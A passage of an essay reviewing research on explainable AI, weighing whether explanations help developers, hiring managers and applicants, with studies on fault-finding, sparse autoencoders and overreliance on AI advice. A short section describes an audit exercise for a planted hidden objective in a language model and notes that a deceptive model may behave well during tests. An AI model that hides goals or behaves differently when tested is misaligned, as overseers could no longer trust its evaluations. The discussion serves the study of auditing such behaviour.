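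People who had received real explanations made smaller errors on the test than those who had received placebos (p = 0.0025), but both groups were equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. The comparison with the third group was less clear, since real explanations led to significantly higher bonus payments for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not to significantly smaller errors (p = 0.073). The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, to teach people the rules of a pension calculator, so the experiment is better evidence about how to run a user study than about any XAI method.

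Placebos would be useful in tests on developers too, since a new tool may help a developer find a fault simply by making her look harder. For saliency maps, a good placebo would be the output of Adebayo and colleagues' edge detector, which looks similar.

### Matching the test to the reader

Even if XAI exists to benefit society, it doesn't follow that every method must be tested on lay people. As Biecek and Samek argue, there is no point in testing a chart on a lay person like April if only developers will use it.

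Suh and colleagues compare explanations to drugs, which companies test in clinical trials before selling. This is a good argument for testing whatever the company sends to April. But clinical trials recruit patients who have the disease, and the developer's chart is more like a microscope, which doesn't need a clinical trial. Someone should still check that developers can learn something useful from the chart.

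In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König argue that researchers can work out what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon through conceptual analysis and mathematics, but need human studies to learn which explanations are good for a particular person. They admit that researchers could in principle skip the theory and test everything on people, but there are endless possible explanations, and without a theory nobody would know which to try. They also think formal tests can be enough if earlier studies have tested that type of explanation on people, or if the purpose is just to estimate a quantity quickly and accurately.

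*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) calls user studies indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative and usable, but says researchers adopted them too quickly, without clear guidelines, and produced confusing results that are hard to compare. It proposes validating the building blocks of an explanation system in context. The company could formally test the program that calculates how much April's gap lowered her rank, and test the letter that tells her this with applicants.

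Doshi-Velez and Kim's principle that an evaluation should match what the researchers claim leads to much the same place. Applied to the hiring system, it might give these tests:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| These units cause the gap penalty | Switch them off and rerun the applications |
| This chart helps developers find faults | Plant a fault and see how many developers find it with and without the chart |
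| This display helps managers choose | Have managers choose applicants with the display, with a placebo and with the ranking alone |
| This letter helps applicants contest a mistake | Give applicants decisions with known mistakes and see who finds them |

Both sides should be able to accept this. Biecek and Samek object to testing a radiologist's tool on medical students, and Pičulin and colleagues object to studies whose participants are unlike the real users. Moshkovitz and colleagues want to measure whether explanations help people do a task better, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying.

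Researchers still differ over how often they can evaluate explanations without testing them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest replacing some user studies with an automatic measure once researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do a specific task. They say this complements human evaluation but can't fully replace it. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that researchers will have to check each measure carefully.

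The right test can also be hard to run. To test letters on real applicants, the company would have to send some of them a letter it expected to be worse, when they had just been turned down for a job they wanted. Researchers could avoid this by paying volunteers to imagine being rejected, but the volunteers would have little reason to care whether the decision was fair.

### Who the participants stand for

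Even when researchers test explanations on the intended readers, it can be unclear how far the results apply. Peters and Carman found that 88.2% of the 220 user studies they reviewed gave no reason for their number of participants. Yet 68.2% drew conclusions about users or people in general, beyond the population they had studied. Studies with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples.

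Peters and Carman counted a paper as overgeneralising if it contained even one sweeping sentence about a result, however careful the rest was. They defend this strict standard because researchers revise their papers many times and could have qualified the sentence. They also note that a large sample can be unrepresentative if its members are too alike. For example, people with a background in computing respond differently to explanations from other people, so a thousand software engineers may tell the company little about its applicants.

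Researchers can find it hard to recruit a sample that is both large and made up of the right readers, because there are far fewer radiologists than crowd workers. Suh and colleagues distrust studies with only two or three experts. But such a study can show that a display confuses the people it was made for, even though its result shouldn't be generalized to all radiologists.

Applicants are easier to find than radiologists, but they vary more. Shymanski and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and accepted only US residents with an approval rate of at least 98%. These participants probably have practice reading instructions on a screen, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. A rejected applicant may be reading the company's letter on her phone, in her second language, just after learning that she didn't get the job.

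## Whether explanations help developers

Developers are easier to test than applicants, because researchers can plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. If explanations should serve developers first, they ought to help developers find such faults. Several studies have tested this, with mostly disappointing results. Surveys look better for developers, but they measure who uses explanations, not whether explanations help them find faults.

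### Who gets explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model performed badly, and they hoped explanations would help. Some also wanted reasons they could give to customers, or support for the internal audits that financial regulators require.

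The other thirty or so described how their organisations already explained individual decisions. Machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of these explanations and mainly used them to check a model before release. The paper lists eight uses in detail. Five served engineers, three served operators (loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators), and none served anyone in April's position.

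This seems to support Biecek and Samek, but Bhatt and colleagues treat it as a gap between practice and the goal of transparency. They want organisations to close the gap by asking stakeholders in each group what they need from an explanation and how they will use it.

Their interviews also suggest that engineers were the main readers partly because the explanations weren't good enough to show to anyone else. Explanations often clashed with the judgement of experts in the field, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental pattern. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some explanations risked revealing private data. Engineers can tolerate these problems, and a strange explanation may even help them find a fault.

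Practice may have changed since. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 practitioners at 15 companies. Developers still used explanations for debugging, for instance by collecting clearly irrelevant search results and looking for the cause. But they also wanted explanations to win users' trust. One interviewee described telling customers that the app recommended a tea shop because they usually ordered tea at that hour. Wang and colleagues then asked 50 other practitioners how strongly they agreed that the industry used to focus mainly on debugging and now cares as much about users' trust. The average rating was 4.18 out of 5.

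That statement also included the claim that explanations help with maintenance and build trust, so some people may have been agreeing with only that part. It is also about what practitioners consider important, and a company can value users' trust without ever sending an applicant an explanation. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 people, trust and debugging were also about equally common purposes. The later evidence weakens the claim that explanation in industry is mostly for developers, but it doesn't show that people like April now get more explanations.

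Developers are divided about explanation tools. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) showed LIME and SHAP to 17 computer science students and professionals. About as many found the tools helpful as saw no immediate benefit. Half of the experienced participants thought the tools would help at least somewhat in finding faults, and the other half were neutral. The less experienced participants ranged from uncertain to sceptical.

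### Six problems in a dataset

In the best-known study of developers using explanations, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what usually goes wrong in their work. They then built those problems into a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and gave eleven other data scientists the dataset, a trained model and an interpretability tool.

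| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to make predictions about today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One data scientist saw that being exactly 38 appeared to raise a person's income and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart had revealed a fault, but the data scientist took the pattern as a fact about 38-year-olds. Others trusted the tools because they were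 popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model.

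Participants also read the charts more accurately and with less effort when they used a generalised additive model instead of SHAP. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read it directly. The two models in the study were about equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904. This supports Rudin's advice to use readable models, though the two tools also drew their charts differently.

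Weber's third survey had a similar result. He introduced two faults into a dataset of Californian house prices. He replaced the income figure in a quarter of the records for expensive areas, and he swapped the labels on longitude and the number of households. An explanation of the model showed latitude as very important and longitude as hardly mattering, which makes little sense for a location. Of 21 participants, only two found one of the faults using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. The participants still had a good impression of both tools. Two thirds of them were students, so professionals might do better.

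Everyone in these experiments had an explanation tool, so we can't tell how many faults they would have found without one. But the results show that technical training doesn't guarantee that a person will read an explanation critically, so Biecek and Samek can't cite developers' expertise as a reason to skip testing explanations on people.

### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer most needs an explanation when a model's predictions look right but depend on the wrong part of the input. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created this problem by training a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. When they showed it the backgrounds alone, it still classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time. The feature attribution methods they tested correctly highlighted the background.

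The same methods helped much less with another fault. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures and compared the highlighting on those pictures with the highlighting from a model trained on the right labels. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so a developer could hardly have used the highlighting to find the mislabelled pictures.

They then asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sold software for recognising dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and one of three kinds of highlighting, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model. The median ratings for the three kinds of highlighting were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. The testers said they had judged the model with wrong labels mostly by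 its predictions, which were visibly wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Many noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place, but some would still have sold the model.

The testers could at least see the backgrounds that misled the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers asked what happens when people don't know what to look for. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and measured how strongly each model did so:

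spurious score = probability that adding the mark changes the prediction to the label linked with that mark

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1. In the hiring system, the developer could compute a similar score by adding a gap to applications that had earned an invitation and counting how many were then rejected.

The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, judged models that recognised dog breeds. Only some of them were told that the models might rely on spurious marks. Their median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

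| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pictures | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty models. With a warning, only the people who saw scores for named concepts did so, and that method requires someone to name the suspicious concept in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for unknown faults. That seems slightly harsh, because people who saw highlighting or concepts rated the faulty models a point lower than the sound ones, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A developer who moves from "probably fine" to "not sure" may investigate further.

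But she may also investigate faults that don't exist. When the researchers added a tag to a picture, the attribution methods tended to highlight the tag even for models that didn't use it. Another 2022 paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown faults, and argues that some types may be effective after all.

Real conditions are probably harder than these experiments. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that researchers usually show participants cases in which the fault is present. They illustrate the problem with a model that judges film reviews. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data, and the model learned to treat the word as praise. On reviews containing it, the model did no better than chance. But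 fewer than 3.3% of reviews were affected, so someone who read explanations for 20 random reviews would have at best an even chance of seeing a single affected one:

1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.49

She would then still have to notice that the highlighted word was a problem and not a harmless detail.

These results are a problem for the developer-first position. Krishnan's argument that people can often manage without explanations was weakest where nobody suspects a fault, and explanations were supposed to help there. But in these experiments, explanations worked best when people already suspected the fault. A developer with that suspicion could have tested it without an explanation, by adding a gap to some applications and checking whether their ranks changed.

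### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Most of these experiments used small image models or tables of data, and methods from before 2020. Mechanistic interpretability researchers hoped to do better by looking inside the network, and for several years their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and each number is involved in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of *features* drawn from a much larger set. Its training minimises

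(error in rebuilding the original numbers)² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. If all goes well, each feature stands for one idea, such as baseball. Someone, usually another language model, then labels the feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Turning a feature up should make the model talk about that idea.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler ways of doing the same job, a kind of comparison Orgad and colleagues want from interpretability research. It used 500 concepts and two small Google models. In the steering test, each method had to make a model work a concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these marks, so marks of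 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them gave zero. In the detection test, each method had to recognise texts containing the concept. A score of 0.5 on this test is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning (further training) | 0.615 | not tested |
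| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Sparse autoencoders were far worse than prompting at steering a model, and worse than counting words at detecting concepts. Using labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore not be a good way to control it.

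The simpler methods had an advantage, because most of them learned from labelled examples of each concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without them. Prompting is also hard to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. And the labels given to the autoencoders' features were often poor. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them with the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA at steering, but not to prompting. The improvement isn't due to labels alone, because the researchers also dropped features that seemed unlikely to steer well and tuned the strength for each one separately.

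In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar trouble. They reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at spotting harmful intent in users' requests when these differed from the training examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. It takes little computation to train and doesn't explain much about how the model works. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

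The best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for, as Nanda says. A probe needs a labelled concept, but a developer browsing features might come across one for gaps between jobs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested similar uses. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple alternatives achieved similar results. Sparse autoencoders can still be useful in such cases, but a developer has little reason to choose them over a simpler method. Korznikov and colleagues add that nobody knows which features a real language model has, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them.

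### Looking for a planted objective

The most encouraging evidence is the Anthropic exercise that Amodei described, in which several teams found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools. Unlike the quality testers in the dog-breed experiments, these teams were specialists working on a language model, and they could investigate until they had an answer instead of rating a few screens.

The exercise shows that specialists can find a flaw they have not been told about, which is closer to the developer's real task than anything in AxBench. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find. A developer about to release the hiring system doesn't know whether there is one, and many of Kaur and colleagues' participants explained away oddities that someone hunting for a flaw would have pursued. A team's success with interpretability tools shows that the tools were responsible only if a similar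 team without them does worse.

In their review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues argue that testing a model's behaviour isn't enough, because a deceptive model may behave well during tests. But they also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. The risks they list include taking researchers' effort away from other work and creating false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding, as happened with the data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38.

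### When the reader is another AI

Some of these problems may come from having people read the explanations. A person tires after a few dozen, but an AI agent could read one for every application the company has received, which would largely remove the sampling problem that Idahl and colleagues describe. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of their six research approaches, and discuss agents that do this work as one of its uses in safety.

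AI systems already do much of the work of reading explanations. In AxBench, one language model had written the feature labels, another wrote the prompts, and a third judged the results. No person had to understand a feature for the experiment to work. If an agent reads a tool's output, finds the gap penalty and removes it, April benefits as much as if the developer had done it. So it seems an explanation can be useful without a human reader, and for this step it doesn't matter whether a human could have understood it.

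Miller's formula that someone explains something to someone doesn't obviously exclude a machine as the recipient, though he might answer that one program passing data to another isn't explanation. In the model by Baskar and colleagues, the machine already receives explanations from the human, and one sign that they are intelligible to it is that it performs better afterwards. An agent that repairs the ranking more successfully with an explanation than without one would pass that test.

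AI readers also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues blame part of the sparse autoencoders' poor performance on the automatic labels, which tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results partly by returning to human-chosen tags. An agent might make the same error with the hiring model by labeling a feature "mentions of 2020" when it responds to gaps between jobs.

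Someone would have to catch such an error, and someone has to decide whether a penalty for gaps is a fault at all. If people still make that decision, the agent has to tell the developer what it found and why she should believe it. She then has a written explanation from an AI system, which is easy to read but hard to check. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability and ways of combining it with human analysis, which would make little sense if people were not needed. Using an agent means a person has less to read, but the interaction problem returns when the agent reports its findings.

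### What remains of the case for developers first

Biecek and Samek's best argument is that a repair helps everyone who depends on the model, and none of these experiments contradicts it. If the developer finds the gap penalty before the company uses the system, all 600 applicants with gaps benefit, whatever tool she used. But the experiments weaken the assumption that she will find the penalty through explanations. A company that wants to protect applicants might do better to spend its money on varied test applications, a readable model or a linear probe, and to use explanations to follow up on what looks odd.

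The poor results could be a reason to do more research for developers, which Biecek and Samek complained that researchers had neglected. This argument is reasonable for methods that researchers designed for debugging and have hardly tested. It is less convincing for SHAP and LIME, which developers have used for years, or for sparse autoencoders, which have already had a lot of attention. Researchers will need to test any method they choose on developers who don't know where the fault is, or whether there is one, and include a group that works without explanations.

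## Whether explanations help end users

End users rarely look for faults in a model. A hiring manager, for example, uses a model's ranking of candidates to decide whom to interview. An explanation could help her in at least four ways, but researchers have often measured one and drawn conclusions about another.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one understands | Ask people to rate their understanding | The manager says she understands how the system ranks applicants |
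| Predicting the model | Have people guess its outputs | She guesses where a new applicant will rank |
| Deciding better | Compare people's decisions with the right answers | More of the people she interviews turn out to be good at the job |
| Knowing when to reject advice | Count how often people correct the model's mistakes | She interviews April although the system wrongly ranked her tenth |

People can predict a system's output without questioning it. For example, a manager who knows that the system penalises gaps between jobs could predict April's rank exactly and still go along with it.

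### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. For some, the model used two facts about each apartment, its size and number of bathrooms, and for others it used eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predicted price. The two models gave the same predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

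In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the prediction, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

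The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

In the later experiments, participants who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier ones when they wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. The disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had given people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. A manager busy studying how the system weighed April's test results could likewise miss a line in her application that the system had misread.

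### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Many studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was nearly always more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. So anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their score.

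Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On every task, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing only how confident the AI was, and they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

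These effects can cancel out. Suppose the hiring system gives the manager good advice about 70 applicants and bad advice about 30, and she decides correctly whenever she rejects bad advice.

| | Good advice she accepts | Bad advice she rejects | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 74 |
| With explanations | 63 of 70 | 11 of 30 | 74 |

If the company looked only at how often she used the system, it would think the explanations had worked.

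Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this with explanations that also argued for the alternative answer when the AI was unsure. These did not significantly improve people's accuracy either.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who can predict an AI's answers also decide well with its help. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. The AI was right three quarters of the time. Its explanations either listed the ingredients it had recognised or showed four meals it had classed as similar. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers. Another 102 made their own decisions, 65 of them with explanations.

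The people predicting the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals, but they were equally accurate with explanations that showed ingredients. The people making decisions preferred the ingredients and trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with similar meals.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. A person has to study the explanation to predict the AI, but can skip it when deciding about a meal. When they asked eleven other people to think aloud while deciding, most preferred the similar meals, as the predictors had. Talking may have made them think harder.

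This study's results are more favorable to explanations than its title suggests. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice and 74% with advice and explanations (p = 0.02). Only 19 people received advice without explanations, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### What newer studies find

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. He measured differences in accuracy in standard deviations so that he could compare studies with different tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the advice alone. On a task where scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the explanations would have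 added about one point.

Even that may be an overestimate. The benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. It was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles found a similarly small effect. So the pattern Bansal and colleagues saw largely holds, at least for accuracy. Haag did not analyse whether people got better at rejecting bad advice, and he left out studies in which people predicted the model.

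Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which examples of similar cases were the only kind of explanation that improved non-experts' decisions. That fits the result with the similar meals. Still, Haag's average for examples was only 0.07, with wide uncertainty, so a company can't count on examples to help.

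Explanations can also help a great deal on some tasks even when the average effect is small. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
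|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The last column combines the other two. For the language model's explanations, it is

0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5.

Unlike those in the invented example above, these explanations raised both numbers. The people who read them were also the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. These newer, machine-written explanations did better than the expert ones, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study and had disappointed there. However, each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

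Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In an experiment with 100 people, all forms of AI help produced similar accuracy. People who read a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check a written argument against the wording of an LSAT question and see if a step doesn't follow. In hiring, the manager can check that the explanation describes April's record correctly, but not that the system drew the right conclusion from it, because nothing in her application settles whether she would be good at the job.

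### Feeling that one understands

People's own reports are weak evidence that they understand. Rozenblit and Keil found that people were overconfident about how well they understood everyday objects, an overconfidence they called the "illusion of explanatory depth". It shrank once people tried to explain how the objects worked. People can easily mistake familiarity with a thing for knowing how it works, and they discover the gap only when they have to use what they know.

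An explanation from an AI could encourage the same mistake. It gives a person the experience of having had something explained, but doesn't usually ask her to do anything with it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
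| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made them more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

This matters for the popular recent idea of having language models put technical explanations into plain words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME in seven settings, including credit risk and factory inspection. Each participant saw every chart both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read it and what it meant in that case. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used XAI tools gained most.

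The charts are hard to read, so the text may well have helped. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read a chart correctly afterwards, and they acknowledge that text that sounds logical might create only an illusion of understanding. They recommend comprehension checks and tests of whether people notice errors.

The researchers had also told the language model to present the chart as a decision support tool and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about a faulty circuit board therefore ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That statement could lead readers to trust the prediction more even if they hadn't understood the heatmap.

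Like the fake-review study by Naveed and colleagues, this study shows that language models can write explanations that lay readers like. A company that wants to know whether April understood her letter should ask her what would happen to an application with a shorter gap.

### Letting lay people experiment

People might understand more if they could experiment with a model themselves. Lincroft and colleagues tested this with PatchLens, a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect and alter a language model's internal states. Users can read these states with the logit lens, the technique from the philosophy students' workshop, and copy a state from one prompt into another. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Rome". If the user drags a state from the middle of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the matching place in the Colosseum prompt, the answer changes to "Paris".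 The user has then shown that the copied state carried information the answer depended on.

The design grew out of that workshop, where the thirteen students struggled most to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. One student produced more graphs than they could read, and several wanted to change the model's states, not just view them. Lincroft and colleagues responded by adding the copying feature and a tutorial of ready-made experiments.

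They then recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a widely used interactive tutorial on the parts of a language model. After using their assigned tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. Each session, including surveys, took about an hour. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66.

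Lincroft and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer to 0.34 more. It includes zero, so they can't claim that either tool taught people more. They don't conclude that the tools are equally good either. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 answers or more, and the interval includes differences that large in Transformer Explainer's favour, so failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. The result does make it unlikely that PatchLens taught people much more, since the interval excludes an advantage of more than about a third of a question.

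The comparison had other problems. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer taught and the PatchLens tutorial did not. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Neither group took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

The groups behaved very differently, however. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. Some of this difference is due to the tools, since PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already entered. But Transformer Explainer also accepts any text, and its users did little more than add words to the default sentence.

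The PatchLens users mostly put their own content into templates from the tutorial. One lesson showed that a model knows only what is in the prompt, and a participant tested this with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This was a sensible experiment, and the workshop students might have benefited from such a template. But users can write prompts without understanding the answers, and there is no sign in the test scores that the extra activity helped.

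Participants' own ratings of how much they had learned were a poor way to compare the tools. The PatchLens group rated their ability to explain the material at 3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30 in the other group, but answered fewer questions correctly. The ratings were still somewhat informative within each group, where people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher.

We also don't know whether people who understand a language model use it more wisely. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting results. Puppart and Aru gave people a short lesson on how a model works and what its limits are. Afterward, people still accepted wrong recommendations, and they ignored correct ones more often. But Clerc and colleagues found that students judged a model's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

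### Neglected interaction, or the wrong remedy?

Miller could reasonably say that most of these experiments didn't test what he recommends. The researchers gave everyone the same formula, highlighting or text, regardless of what each person wanted to know. Few participants could ask why the model gave one answer and not another, and those who could, in the study by Mindlin and colleagues, were better at predicting the model's answers.

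Changing what people do with the advice also seems to help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance (accepting an AI's wrong output) into two kinds. Some, like Miller's evaluative AI, make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others explain the system so that people know how reliable it is. The two can be combined, as in work by Li and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people more accurate at predicting diabetes.

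But some of the best remedies in this section don't explain the model. The note that fixed the problem with the odd apartments was about the apartment. A company can have the manager write down her own judgement before she sees the ranking, and it doesn't need to tell her how the ranking works. These results support Miller's claim that designers have neglected interaction, but they give much less support to the idea that the interaction should provide explanations.

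A company could also use a rule to make some of the manager's decisions about when to trust the system. Cohen and colleagues used people's existing answers to the visual puzzles to calculate how accurate a simple rule would have been. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was clearly more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that people achieved when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule wasn't tested in a new experiment, but the result suggests that a good rule may help some operators more than a good explanation would.

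Such a rule works only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong. A hiring model trained on the decisions of managers who turned away people with employment gaps would rank April tenth with high confidence. That confidence would give the manager no reason to look again, but an explanation that mentioned the gap might. Explanations therefore seem most useful to operators when a decision is based on bad reasons and the operator knows enough to recognise them as bad.

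The participants in these studies were making decisions with an AI's help, rating explanations or learning how a model works. None was in April's position of having just received a decision about themselves. April can't accept or reject the system's advice, so an experiment on the manager's accuracy can't show whether an explanation would help April find a mistake and challenge it.

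## Whom the law says an explanation is owed to

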